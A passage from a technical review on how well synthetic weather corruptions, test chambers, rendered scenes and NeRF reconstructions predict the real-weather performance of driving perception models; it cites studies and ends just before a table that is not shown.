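| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% | 59% |

Artificial snow is a fairly good basis for comparing segmentation models, even though Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge that it looks different from real snow to people. Artificial fog is only a little better than chance. Oddly, the frost corruption, which overlays a photograph of frost on the image, predicts performance in real fog better than the fog corruption does.

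That oddity may be due to chance, because the confidence intervals overlap widely. With 26 models, the 95% interval for the fog correlation runs from about −0.04 to 0.65, and the one for frost against fog runs from 0.40 to 0.84. Both are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the models as independent and six of them are different sizes of one architecture. The interval for snow, 0.72 to 0.94, lies entirely above the one for fog.

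A low correlation doesn't by itself prove that the artificial fog is unrealistic. If the real fog were so light that all models scored nearly the same, chance would decide their ranking and no test could predict it. The result also applies only to a crude kind of fog. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) contrasts the simplified, fixed-setting fog in such benchmarks with the physically based models common in automated driving. Fog computed from each pixel's distance might give a correlation higher than 0.349, or it might not. Agnihotri and colleagues listed depth-aware corruptions as future work.

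### Can developers stop recording bad weather?

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the correlation for the mean that "we do not need to go into the wild to capture images" with such changes, but their results for fog and night contradict this. A team that used the fog corruption to choose between two segmentation models for a foggy region would pick the worse one about four times in ten. Later in the study, they write that synthetic corruptions are not reliable for every condition, which is much more consistent with the table.

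The comparison for night has a simpler flaw, which is that the brightness corruption in ImageNet-C brightens images, whereas night darkens them. In the published code, the corruption adds a fixed amount to the brightness of every pixel, about 30% of the full range at severity 3. The correlation of 0.270 therefore shows that resistance to overexposure only weakly predicts performance in the dark. It does not show how well a corruption that darkens images would predict performance at night.

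None of the 15 corruptions simulates rain. A quarter of the ACDC images show rain, so it affects the correlation for the mean, but the study can't provide a separate correlation for rain. It might be as high as for snow or as low as for fog. The snow correlation, the highest in the table, is irrelevant to a developer whose operational design domain includes rain but no snow.

Giving up real recordings because of this study would also be somewhat circular. Agnihotri and colleagues needed thousands of real, labelled images to learn that the snow corruption works and the fog corruption mostly doesn't, and they couldn't have learned this from the artificial images alone.

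### What a high correlation leaves open

Of the 15 corruptions in the mean, 11 are kinds of noise, blur or digital distortion unrelated to weather. Yet the mean correlates with performance in real weather at 0.759, most likely because better models tend to do better on everything. Agnihotri and colleagues also found that each model's score on the corruption it handled worst, weather or not, correlated with the ACDC scores slightly more strongly than the mean did, which is consistent with this explanation.

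The models' general quality alone could produce the whole correlation. If scores on clean images correlate at 0.87 with both scores on corrupted images and scores in real bad weather, and the latter two have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.87 × 0.87, or 0.76. In that case, the corruption scores would add no information about performance in bad weather beyond what the clean scores already give. We can't tell from the published correlations whether this is the case, because the study compares the ACDC scores with corruption scores and not with scores on clean Cityscapes images. Anyone who has all three sets of scores could easily check.

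The correlation also depends on the range of models compared. Some models in a set that runs from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023) differ greatly in quality, and almost any test will detect those differences. A developer usually chooses between a few recent models with similar scores on clear images. Among these, the correlation could be much lower than 0.759, and the percentages in the last column of the table would fall with it.

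Correlation also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so r can be 1 even if every miss rate is wrong by the same factor, as in the earlier example of light and heavy artificial fog. A team could try to correct for this by fitting a line to models for which it has both synthetic and real scores, then using the line to predict a new model's real score. With the correlation for snow, the typical prediction error would still be half the typical spread between models. For fog it would be 94% of the spread, which is little better than guessing the average.

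(Even an exact prediction of the segmentation score would not be a miss rate. A pedestrian 40 metres away covers very few pixels, and a model can lose that pedestrian with almost no effect on its score.)

### Artificial weather and a classifier trained on real weather

A simpler check leaves out the perception model. In *A-BDD*, Assion, Gressner and colleagues (2024) tested whether a classifier trained on real photographs of weather would recognise artificial weather. They trained it on 4,310 pictures from the internet, sorted into fog, rain, snow and sun, and it classified 78.5% of a cleaned selection of ACDC images correctly. Then they showed it 35 altered versions of a set of 1,820 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large public driving dataset. The altered versions had fog, rain, overcast skies or sun glare at five strengths.

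The fog was generated using an estimated depth map. From the third strength upwards, the classifier labelled over 91% of these images as fog, and 99% in the best set. Assion and colleagues also made foggy images with Albumentations, an open-source augmentation library, but the classifier labelled at most 43% of any of those sets as fog. Two artificial fogs on the same photographs can thus differ greatly in how closely they resemble real fog to a network.

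The classifier did not recognise the synthetic rain as reliably. The most elaborate version combined streaks, a wet road, drops on the lens, a grey sky and some fog. The classifier labelled over 91% of these images as fog at the three highest strengths, and even at the lowest it labelled 46% as fog and only about 10% as rain. A team that used the images for a rain test might be testing something closer to fog. However, the classifier may also have given too much weight to low contrast, as it mislabelled about one in five real images.

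A weather classifier's recognition of artificial fog is weak evidence, in either direction, about whether the images are good test data. The classifier can identify fog from a pale sky and a blurred horizon even when the artificial fog leaves a pedestrian at 40 metres far too visible. A pedestrian detector would then pass the test and fail on the road, and the classifier's result would not have revealed the problem.

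The same study also shows that real rain differs between datasets. Assion and colleagues found that many of the adverse-weather images in BDD100K were hard to tell from fair-weather ones, with only small puddles on the street to indicate rain. A segmentation model trained on BDD100K scored 61.4% on that dataset's validation images and 50.7% on ACDC's rain images. Some of this drop may come from different streets and cameras. ACDC includes a clear-weather picture of each scene that could help separate their effect from that of the rain, but the clear pictures had no labels. Results on artificial rain could therefore match those on one real dataset but not another, and a developer would need to know which dataset resembles the rain in the operational design domain.

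### A reversed ranking in camera tracking

Two members of the Agnihotri group returned to the question with a task in which errors build up over time. Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026), in *Failure or Drift?*, tested software that estimates a camera's path from its video, which an automated vehicle can use to track its position. They altered one drive from the KITTI dataset in 115 ways and compared two learned trackers, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, by how far the estimated path strayed from the true one.

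Which tracker had the smaller error depended on the kind of corruption. DPVO did better in 30 of 43 comparisons under corruptions that treat the image as flat, but DROID-SLAM did better in all 33 under corruptions that account for the scene's depth or structure. Thomas and colleagues attribute the reversal to the second group being more realistic. But the groups also contain different effects, with fog and rain only in the depth-based group and snow and frost only in the flat one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the role of depth.

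They then compared three artificial conditions with real drives from 4Seasons, a dataset recorded in different weather and light. Each number is DPVO's error minus DROID-SLAM's, in metres, so a negative number means that DPVO was better.

| Artificial condition | Advantage of DROID-SLAM | Real drive | Advantage of DROID-SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain with changed contrast | 18.0 m | Rainy afternoon | 16.4 m |
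| Fog with changed contrast | 2.3 m | Winter morning | 5.2 m |
| Changed brightness and contrast | 5.5 m | Evening | −10.9 m |

The synthetic and real rankings agree for two of the three conditions, but this is weak evidence that one predicts the other. DROID-SLAM ranked first in every synthetic condition, so picking it each time without running a test would have been right just as often. Guessing by coin toss would also get at least two of the three right half the time. In addition, each condition had only one real drive, with a different route and camera from the synthetic ones, and the ranking of the two trackers can change between routes even in clear weather. The near match for rain is encouraging, but we can't tell from one drive whether it would recur.

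Stronger corruption did not always make the task harder. As the artificial rain increased from severity 1 to 5, DROID-SLAM's error fell from 112 to 88 metres. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the rain changed which parts of the image the tracker could use and led it to a different path. A team that assumes milder rain is easier and tests only at the highest severity could miss the worst case.

A third tracker, the older ORB-SLAM2, often returned no usable path, while the learned trackers always returned one, however wrong. The difference matters for a vehicle because its software can switch to another sensor when a path is missing but may act on a wrong one. An average error over the completed runs would not show this difference.

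### Newer models and 3D detection

Benchmarks for newer kinds of models still use artificial weather. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about videos, adds rain, snow, darkness or fog to the videos behind 3,000 groups of questions about road accidents. Each effect has one fixed setting, so the results can show that a model's answers get worse when the picture is degraded, but not how they change as the effect gets stronger.

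*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, matches its artificial weather more closely to real weather. For rain and for snow, it measures two image properties that distinguish real bad weather from clean pictures. At each strength, the artificial weather's values must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of those in real photographs. This rules out rain that is far too heavy or too faint. *CrowdCC* states that the check covers only appearance and does not establish whether models would rank the same in real weather.

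None of the studies in this comparison tested 3D object detectors. Their results for camera images may not apply to lidar detectors, because fog affects lidar data differently. A snow corruption that ranks segmentation models accurately could be useless for ranking lidar detectors.

A developer could measure the correlation between synthetic-corruption scores and real bad-weather scores for its own models and sensors, but it would rarely have enough models to estimate it precisely. With five models, an observed correlation of 0.87 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.99. The developer would also need to test all five on real bad-weather data, and those results would already give the ranking that the synthetic test was supposed to predict.

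## What does an augmented recording leave out?

Tests with artificial fog ranked segmentation models only a little better than chance, and the correlation alone doesn't explain why. A developer can look for the reasons by comparing how weather affects a street and a sensor with how an augmentation program changes a stored image. Many of the differences have known physical causes. Better programs could remove some of these differences, but others require new recordings.

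### Rain on a dry afternoon

Suppose a car records a street on a dry, sunny afternoon, with a pedestrian in a dark coat 40 metres ahead, and the test team then adds rain of 25 millimetres per hour. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, describe a careful way to do this. Their program treats the many drops that are too small or too far away to fill a pixel as a thin fog. Over a distance of d kilometres, the share of light that passes through it is

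t = e^(−0.312 · R^0.67 · d)

where R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour. The program then simulates the fall of the larger drops and draws each one as a streak, slanted to suit the speed of the car. At 25 millimetres per hour, t is 0.90 at 40 metres. If the veil has a brightness of 200, the coat's brightness rises only from 40 to 56, and the pedestrian remains easy to make out between the streaks. The rest of the street stays dry:

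| Part of the scene | In real rain | In the augmented recording |
|---|---|---|
| Sky and light | Overcast and dim | Sunshine and hard shadows |
| Road | A film of water that reflects lamps and sky | Dull, dry asphalt |
| Pedestrian | Wet coat, perhaps an umbrella | Dry coat, no umbrella |
| Other cars | Headlamps on, lower speed, spray behind them | Headlamps off, dry-weather speed, no spray |
| Windscreen or lens | Drops and moving wipers | Clean glass |

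The streaks that the program adds may be the least important effect of rain. The real rain images that Tremblay and colleagues took from nuScenes are dark and show no falling rain, but blurred drops on the lens hide parts of the view. The program does not reproduce these drops.

They also ran the object detector YOLOv2 on real and artificial rain. Its score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100% and falls with both missed and false detections. On real images, it was 32.5% in clear weather and 16.3% in rain. (Another table in their paper gives 24.7% and 11.1% for the same comparison, also a drop of about half.) Physics-based rain lowered the score from 34.6% to 20.4%, but only at 200 millimetres per hour, an extreme storm for some regions. Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) measured a peak of 112 millimetres per hour at an outdoor test site in England that ran for more than two years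 (*Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera*).

Tremblay and colleagues added gloom and wet surfaces by training a generative network to turn clear images into rainy ones, then drew rain streaks on top. At a simulated 100 millimetres per hour, the score on these images was 7.5%, less than half the score in real rain. The first method therefore seems to produce images that are too easy, while the second makes them too hard. But the 609 real rain images came from only 15 scenes on other streets, and nobody had measured how hard it was raining. Driving datasets often lack such measurements. *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors* notes that nuScenes and two others describe the weather in words, without a measured rain rate or visibility.

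A list of missing effects doesn't show which of them change a test result. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed, only 61 report more than one kind of measure, such as sensor data together with driving behaviour. Even reporting more than one kind doesn't establish which discrepancy changes the result.

### Drops on the glass

A raindrop on a windscreen or camera cover is too close to be in focus. It also bends light from a wide angle into one patch of the image, so the patch shows a blur of sky and street instead of what is directly behind the drop.

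Smith and colleagues measured the sharpness of a camera's image during two spells of rain on one day. The first reached 112 millimetres per hour and the second stayed below 7, but the lighter rain sometimes reduced sharpness more. Sharpness held steady for the first half hour of the second spell, then became erratic as drops formed on the camera's window. The researchers probably underestimated the effect, because they excluded images in which drops hid the target.

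A program can draw raindrops on the glass. *Development of an Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification* derives their density, size and speed from the rainfall. But if light rain can degrade perception more than heavy rain, rainfall alone is a poor basis for simulating the drops, and the program also has to account for how long the glass has been wet. On a car, wipers, airflow and dirt matter as well.

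Drops on a lidar's cover cause missing points and weaker returns. Pao, Howorth and colleagues (2024), in *Investigation of Automotive LiDAR Vision in Rain from Material and Optical Perspectives*, found that this degradation depends strongly on the cover's material. In an extreme case from *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021), a lidar without a rotating housing collected a thin film of water and lost 96% of its points. Better modelling can add drops to an augmented recording, but developers can only learn which drops to simulate from recordings made with the actual camera or lidar housing.

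### The camera's own processing

Real fog weakens the light before the camera adds its noise, whereas augmentation applies fog to a recording that already contains noise. In the earlier example, the fog limits visibility to 50 metres. If the clear recording has noise of about 2 brightness levels, then at 40 metres the program reduces the contrast between the coat and a bright background from 160 levels to 15, but it also reduces the noise from 2 levels to 0.2. The coat therefore stands out from the noise as clearly as before, and a network could recover most of the hidden detail by stretching the contrast, although rounding to whole brightness levels destroys some of it. In a real camera, 15 levels of contrast would come with at least 2 levels of noise. The test team can correct this by adding noise after the fog.

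Another error arises because stored pixel values aren't proportional to light. Before saving an image, a camera brightens the dark tones, typically by raising the amount of light, as a share of the maximum, to the power 1/2.2. The fog formula applies to light, so the program should convert the stored values to light before using it and convert them back afterwards. The coat at 40 metres is then 8 levels darker than the fog, compared with 15 if the program skips the conversion. Skipping it makes the pedestrian almost twice as visible and could produce false confidence.

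*SynFog* (2024) simulates the whole path from the light in the scene to the stored image. To check this, its developers photographed objects in an indoor fog chamber and rebuilt the chamber in 3D. Their simulated images resembled the photographs more closely than images from the standard formula did. This supports the method, but the comparison covered how the images look and didn't measure a perception model's errors.

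Exposure is harder to correct. A camera sets it according to the brightness of the whole scene, which fog changes. Smith and colleagues' camera overexposed the white parts of its target as the daylight varied after sunrise on a foggy morning. The rain program of Tremblay and colleagues imitates exposure control by restoring the image's original average brightness, but it can't recover light that the recording never captured. A pixel at the maximum value of 255 may show a white van or the sun, so the file doesn't show how much light should reflect off a wet road. *SemanticSpray++* (2024), a dataset of drives on wet surfaces, contains frames in which such reflections overexpose the image and hide the car ahead. Modelling this glare requires recordings with a wider brightness range than ordinary files have.

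Compression causes a similar problem of order, because it discards faint detail to save space. In a clear recording, the coat's outline is strong enough to survive compression, and the program fades it afterwards. In real fog, the outline is already faint before compression, which may remove it entirely. A team can approximate this by compressing the altered image again, but should do so only if the perception model in the vehicle also receives compressed images.

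### Wet roads, umbrellas and slower cars

Dry asphalt is rough and scatters light in all directions. On a wet road, water fills the small hollows and reflects light more like a mirror, so headlamps and tail lamps appear a second time on the surface. A model might report a reflected lamp as another vehicle, and a recording of a dry road can't reveal that error.

Rain, darkness, headlamps and wet asphalt usually occur together, and their effects don't simply add up. Tremblay and colleagues found that as rain increased, a detector's score fell more steeply on images that already looked wet than on dry ones. A team that tests one effect at a time could therefore underestimate the combined effect.

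A generative network can make a street look wet. In a survey with 67 participants, translated images scored 0.68 for realism on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.77 for real photographs and 0.44 for images with physics-based rain. But the network drew the reflection of a pole that did not exist. It also blurred whole images, probably because it could not separate the scene from the drops on the lens in its training photographs. Accurate reflections require the positions and materials of the objects in the street, which are available in a 3D scene but not in a photograph.

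People also look and behave differently in bad weather. An open umbrella can hide a pedestrian's head and changes the outline a detector has to recognise. Segonne and Duthon (2023), in *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*, recorded 100 pedestrians, some of whom carried an open umbrella, a large cardboard box or a snowboard. A program could paste an umbrella into a dry recording, but somebody has to observe people to learn how they hold umbrellas in the wind or where they cross when they are in a hurry.

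Slower driving in rain can make the real situation easier than the test. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers the 40 metres to the pedestrian in 2.9 seconds, and a camera takes about 86 pictures in that time. At 30 kilometres per hour, it takes 144. An augmented recording of a fast, dry drive gives the model fewer chances to detect the pedestrian, so the model could miss someone in the test whom it would detect on the road. The team can vary the speed in a simulation, but it needs recordings of real drivers in rain to choose realistic values.

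### Spray and wet surfaces in lidar data

Tyres on a wet road throw up a cloud of spray that follows the car. The drops can reflect enough laser light to create false lidar points in empty space. The spray benchmark uses a machine built to produce repeatable spray around ordinary cars. The spray degraded camera and lidar performance but did not affect the radar. The false lidar points caused detectors to report objects that didn't exist.

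Adding rain to a dry recording leaves out the spray that vehicles throw up, unless the program models it separately. The amount of spray depends on speed, the water on the road and the vehicle. *SemanticSpray++* therefore uses recordings made while following a small car and a large van at 50 to 130 kilometres per hour, mostly at a distance of 20 to 30 metres.

*Data Augmentation of Automotive LIDAR Point Clouds under Adverse Weather Situations* models spray by combining about 13,000 lidar frames from a wet motorway with a particle simulation. Each particle represents a lidar detection rather than a drop, because simulating every drop would take too long and few drops produce a detectable echo. *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* (2023) adds a physical spray model to a driving simulator. With enough measurements, better modelling can probably add spray to a recording,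 but the vehicles and speeds measured limit what it can reproduce.

Many lidar weather models have had little testing against real-world data. Haider and colleagues' *A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect* lists how earlier researchers validated their models. Of the twelve entries, six rely on simulation results alone, and only four include a quantitative comparison with measurements.

Measurements can contradict the simplest models, which delete points as echoes weaken. Smith and colleagues found that during natural rain and fog, returns from a highly reflective lidar target became weaker but the number of points on it increased. They suspect that water on the target scattered more light back. Results from artificial rain also vary. In *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe two earlier experiments in which the number of points fell,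 one in which it fell and then partly recovered, and one in which it hardly changed. A dark coat may behave differently from a bright test target, so developers need recordings of the objects their system must detect when those objects are wet.

### Drops that stay and flakes that move

A drop may stay in the same place on a windscreen for seconds, while a snowflake moves between frames. A program that alters each frame separately reproduces neither the drop's persistence nor the snowflake's motion, because it draws a new random pattern for every frame.

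Suppose drops hide a pedestrian in half of all frames. If the augmentation program chooses those frames at random, the chance of hiding the pedestrian for one second, or 30 frames in a row, is about one in a billion. Tracking software combines detections over time, so it can bridge the short gaps that random selection produces. If a real drop covers the pedestrian for a whole second, the software has no detections to use during that time. The artificial recording would therefore be easier for the software to handle, even though both recordings could have the same share of hidden frames.

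Processing each frame separately can also make a test too hard. Tremblay and colleagues' translation network doesn't guarantee consistent images over time, so a wet patch could flicker in a way it wouldn't on a real street. Their physics-based rain avoids this because the simulation follows each drop through space. Better modelling can therefore supply the motion between frames.

Changes over minutes are harder to model. After the heaviest rain, the radar, lidar and camera that Smith and colleagues tested all took time to recover, probably because their windows and the targets were still wet. A test that ends when the simulated rain stops would miss this delay. The length of the delay may depend on the sensor's temperature, among other things, and has to be measured on the installed sensor.

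### The same fog for every sensor

Many vehicles combine camera and lidar data, and some add radar. If a team adds fog only to the camera images, the lidar data still contain a full-strength echo from a pedestrian 40 metres away. The combined model may then pass the test because of an echo that real fog would almost entirely remove. The mismatch between the sensors could also cause a false alarm.

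A program can compute fog's effects on camera and lidar data from the same distances and fog density. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) does this for a whole dataset, but notes that no established standard exists for simulating fog in lidar data. One model it discusses reproduces measurements from a 30-metre fog chamber and may not hold at longer distances. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) adds simulated fog to a clear scene whose layout resembles that of a real foggy scene. The researchers compared the two by eye and found that the false points formed a similar half circle in both.

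Radar's loss in fog depends on the mass of water in the air, whereas the loss of visible light depends mainly on the total cross-section of the droplets, so radar doesn't follow visibility in the same way. Smith and colleagues found that during one foggy morning the radar signal kept getting weaker while visibility stayed low. They attribute this to water collecting on the sensor and the targets. In the heaviest rain, which also contained some hail, the echo from a target 175 metres away fell by 20 decibels, or to a hundredth of its power. Better modelling can reproduce the loss in the air if somebody measures the droplets, but capturing the effect of wet surfaces again requires recordings.

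### Fog chambers and artificial rain

A test track avoids several of these problems because real water lands on the sensor and wets the road. But the recordings count as field data only if the artificial weather matches the weather the system will operate in.

Segonne and Duthon compared fog in PAVIN, a 30-metre French fog and rain chamber, with fog computed from distance. They used a section of the chamber about 18 metres long, ran the same pedestrian detector on both kinds of fog, and report differences of less than 10% in all their comparisons. This is good evidence for the fog formula at short range. But both fogs are artificial, and the pedestrians were never much more than 18 metres away. With 50 metres of visibility, 34% of the light from a pedestrian 18 metres away reaches the camera, compared with 9% from 40 metres. Thickening the fog until visibility falls to about 22 metres would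 also reduce the light from 18 metres to 9%, but the pedestrian would appear more than twice as tall as one 40 metres away.

Droplet size matters too. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) describes two kinds of fog at the same chamber, one with small droplets and one with large. Smaller laboratory chambers often have less choice. According to *Single-Pixel Near-Infrared 3D Image Reconstruction in Outdoor Conditions*, an atomiser that vibrates 1.7 million times per second makes droplets about 3 micrometres wide, and the *SynFog* chamber uses one of the same frequency. Droplets in natural fog are often several times wider. At the same visibility, fog with 3-micrometre droplets contains only about a quarter as much water as fog with 12-micrometre droplets, and would weaken radar only about a quarter as much. A visibility reading alone therefore can't show that a chamber is suitable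 for testing radar.

Artificial rain often falls at a different rate from the one set. Xia and colleagues cite measurements from CARISSMA, a German test facility, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres per hour produced actual rates of 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. At the PAVIN facility, a setting of 175 produced 139. They measured another facility themselves, at 45 points within an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres. Under a single setting, the average rate along different paths ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 millimetres per hour.

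The artificial rain also contained too many small, slow drops compared with about 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain from Zhengzhou, China. The two paths that Xia and colleagues preferred scored only 0.43 and 0.46 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. They suspect that the nozzles break some of the water into mist. Fall height may contribute at other facilities such as PAVIN, which is only 2.2 metres high, because large drops must fall ten metres or more to reach full speed. *Impact of Rainfall on the Detection Performance of Non-Contact Safety Sensors* describes a Japanese facility with nozzles 16 metres above the ground and drops up to about 6 millimetres wide. Even there, changing the nozzle or the water pressure changes the mix of drop sizes.

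Natural rain is also uneven. At the English site, the uncertainty in the rain rate reached about 20 millimetres per hour in the heaviest rain, even with five instruments, partly because the rain varied across the site. But natural rain doesn't vary in the regular pattern that a row of nozzles produces. Smith and colleagues mention a lidar dataset in which a weather chamber's sprinklers appear as vertical pillars, and they warn that chamber walls can affect radar. Better nozzles and calibration can improve the drops, but comparing the chamber's background with an open road requires outdoor recordings.

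### Conditions missing from the list

An augmentation program contains only the conditions that somebody thought to include. If nobody has modelled slush on a radar cover, no snow setting will produce it. Only field recordings can reveal such omissions, but once engineers know about an effect, they can try to model it. *S2R-Bench* (2025) collects real sensor anomalies under various road, weather and lighting conditions and compares them with simulated ones.

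Augmentation also can't show how often a condition occurs. Tremblay and colleagues chose rain rates from 5 to 200 millimetres per hour. At the English site, 1,428 millimetres fell in 1,062 hours of rain, an average of 1.3 per hour, and visibility was below 1,000 metres for 206 hours. Developers need such figures to weight test results by frequency, and weather stations can provide them without a camera. But they don't record how often circumstances coincide, such as a drop covering part of a windscreen as a pedestrian with an umbrella crosses the road at dusk.

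## Do rendered and generated test images give the same verdict as real ones?

A 3D scene can include details that an altered recording leaves out, such as accurate reflections on a wet road. It also contains the position of every pedestrian, so a program can label the images automatically. To check whether a perception model gives the same results on rendered images as on real ones, researchers recreate real scenes and run the model on both versions.

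### Scenes built in a game engine

A game engine draws pictures of a 3D scene from the shapes, materials and lights that designers specify. In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues (2024) of the Dutch research institute TNO used the engine Unity to copy a road junction in Eindhoven. They built the copy from aerial images and a public 3D model of Dutch buildings. A program scattered 1 to 20 vehicles per image along the lanes. For night scenes, they removed the sunlight and lit the junction with street lamps and headlamps. For rain, they adjusted the ground until its reflections resembled those in their recordings.

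They ran two sizes of the detector YOLOv8 on 60 real and 1,000 rendered images for each condition. The table shows the larger detector's average precision on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Condition | Score, real | Score, rendered | Vehicles missed, real | Vehicles missed, rendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.79 | 0.73 | 18% | 20% |
| Day, rain | 0.79 | 0.72 | 16% | 20% |
| Night, dry | 0.76 | 0.56 | 22% | 37% |
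| Night, rain | 0.61 | 0.59 | 35% | 33% |

The rendered images give nearly the right miss rate in daylight, but at night they are misleading about why the detector's score drops. At the real junction, darkness alone lowered the score by 0.03, and rain at night lowered it by another 0.15. In the rendered scene, darkness lowered it by 0.17 and rain didn't lower it any further. The real and rendered results match closely on rainy nights, but this is probably a coincidence. An engineer with only the rendered images would work on detection in the dark, although the detector's real weakness was wet nights.

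However, all 60 real images for each condition come from one 15-minute video, so the rainy night may have been difficult because of that evening's traffic. The rendered scenes also had more trucks per car than the real ones, and the detector often missed the rendered trucks or mistook them for cars. When Fokkinga and colleagues looked at cars alone, the real and rendered scores were closer, but most still differed significantly.

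A copy with the same vehicles in the same places avoids some of these differences. Virtual KITTI, first published in 2016, provides such copies of five drives from KITTI. According to Fokkinga and colleagues, its makers found that tracking software behaved similarly on the originals and the copies. Their own test used the more realistic second edition, again with the larger YOLOv8:

| Scene | Score, real | Score, copy | Labelled vehicles, real | Labelled vehicles, copy |
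|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded city street | 0.75 | 0.63 | 2,898 | 5,327 |
| City road and busy junction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1,226 | 1,417 |
| Junction, car mostly standing | 0.63 | 0.66 | 762 | 747 |
| Forest road | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1,413 | 1,413 |
| Motorway | 0.65 | 0.60 | 6,404 | 8,535 |

The two scenes where the score dropped most also have the most extra labels. Annotators skipped many half-hidden cars in the real images, whereas the program labelled them all in the copies (the researchers removed only boxes less than 15 pixels wide or high). On the city street, the detector missed 345 labelled vehicles in the original and 1,681 in the copy, including some that people could hardly see. Part of the gap comes from the labels and would disappear if both sets followed the same labelling rule. The scenes can also differ even when the numbers of labels are equal. One image of the forest road shows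 at least five cars, but its copy has only three.

Fokkinga and colleagues judged agreement by testing whether the two sets of scores differed significantly. On the city road with the busy junction, the larger detector averaged 0.50 in both sets, yet an image-by-image comparison found a significant difference. A developer needs to know whether the gap is small enough for the purpose of the perception test, which a significance test doesn't show.

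Rendered weather can also change which condition is easiest for detectors. SHIFT, a rendered driving dataset from 2022 with 2.5 million labelled images, has no matching real recordings, so its makers compared it with BDD100K, a dataset of real driving images. Fokkinga and colleagues report that detectors lost accuracy in broadly similar ways on both datasets when the weather or time of day changed, but did best under overcast skies in BDD100K and in clear weather in SHIFT.

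### Reconstructed drives

A program can also reconstruct a street from a recording. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a neural network that learns the colour and density of every point in a scene. To compute a pixel, the program follows the camera's line of sight and adds up the colours of the points along it:

C = Σ Tᵢ · aᵢ · cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the colour of point i, aᵢ is the share of light that the point blocks, and Tᵢ is the share of its light that gets past all the points in front of it. Training adjusts the network until the computed pixels match the recorded ones. A newer method, Gaussian splatting, replaces the network with many soft-edged ellipsoids, which *InstDrive* (2025) describes as faster to render and easier to edit. *Real2Sim* (2026) uses this method to model moving objects separately from the background, so that a developer can edit each one individually. Its renderings closely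 match the recording, but the examples show frames also used to build the reconstruction, which are easier to match than new views.

In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024), Lindström, Hess and colleagues held back some images from nuScenes recordings, reconstructed the scenes from the rest and rendered the missing images. They ran three detectors on the real and rendered versions. Besides the usual score, they measured how well each detector's outputs on the two versions agreed. To do this, they scored its detections on the rendered images using its detections on the real images as the correct labels, then did the reverse and averaged the two results.

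| Detector | Score, real | Score, reconstructed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2% | 13.5% | 46.3% |
| PETR | 38.6% | 20.2% | 55.4% |
| BEVFormer | 38.4% | 29.1% | 76.6% |

PETR and BEVFormer are practically tied on the real images, but BEVFormer is almost nine points ahead on the reconstructed ones. A developer who saw only the reconstructions would mistake BEVFormer's tolerance of rendering errors for better detection. (On a second score, which also counts errors in position, size and speed, BEVFormer leads on both sets, by 5 points on the real images and 11 on the reconstructed ones.)

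These conditions favoured the renderer. Lindström and colleagues left out night scenes and heavy rain because no method at the time could reproduce lens flare and spray. Their reconstruction method treats every road user as a rigid object, which suits cars better than walking pedestrians. Agreement also fell with distance, so the pedestrian at 40 metres would be among the less reliable parts of the test.

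Developers mainly want reconstructions so they can change the drive, for example by moving the car sideways. When Lindström and colleagues shifted the viewpoint by 2 metres, agreement fell from 77% to 60% for BEVFormer and from 62% to 40% for FCOS3D, even after they trained both models to tolerate rendering errors. No real images exist from the new positions, so part of the drop may come from a harder view. When they turned the cameras by 90 degrees, a model that maps road edges and lane markings scored only 5.2%. Training on turned views raised its score to 17.3%, which suggests that the unfamiliar angle caused some of the errors.

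### Training the model to tolerate the simulator

Lindström and colleagues then tried to narrow the gap by changing the detectors. In their most effective method, a second network added typical NeRF errors to ordinary training images, and the detectors continued training on these. The arrows show the change:

| Detector | Score, real | Score, reconstructed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2% → 32.5% | 13.5% → 24.5% | 46.3% → 57.3% |
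| PETR | 38.6% → 31.4% | 20.2% → 26.1% | 55.4% → 67.9% |
| BEVFormer | 38.4% → 37.5% | 29.1% → 33.0% | 76.6% → 80.7% |

This weakens the test if the developer uses the tolerant version only in the simulator and puts the original model on the road, because the test then examines a different model. The developer can avoid this problem by using the tolerant version in the car as well. For PETR, however, that would lower the score on real images by seven points, and it makes little sense to make a detector worse so that it is easier to test. The scores of FCOS3D and BEVFormer changed by less than a point.

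Even if performance on real images holds up, the extra training may teach the model to rely on rendering errors. These errors often look like blur, and a model that has learned to handle blur may cope better with a dirty lens. But it may also learn that a certain kind of smear, which only the renderer produces, usually means a car. It would then detect cars in the simulator that it would miss on the road, giving the developer false confidence. The developer can check for this by measuring agreement on real scenes that played no part in the extra training, preferably with another renderer too. If agreement improves only for the renderer used in the extra training, the smaller gap is not evidence that the simulator has become a better test.

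### Generated drone images

An image generator needs no 3D scene. For the road-debris comparison mentioned at the start, Zhi and colleagues used written instructions to have the generator Nano Banana Pro add debris to real drone frames. An automatic screen and a human reviewer rejected implausible images. Annotators then drew the bounding boxes by hand and a second person checked them, so the study avoids most of the problems of reused labels.

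The table breaks down the drop in F1 on the generated images. The share of debris found follows from the study's counts per image:

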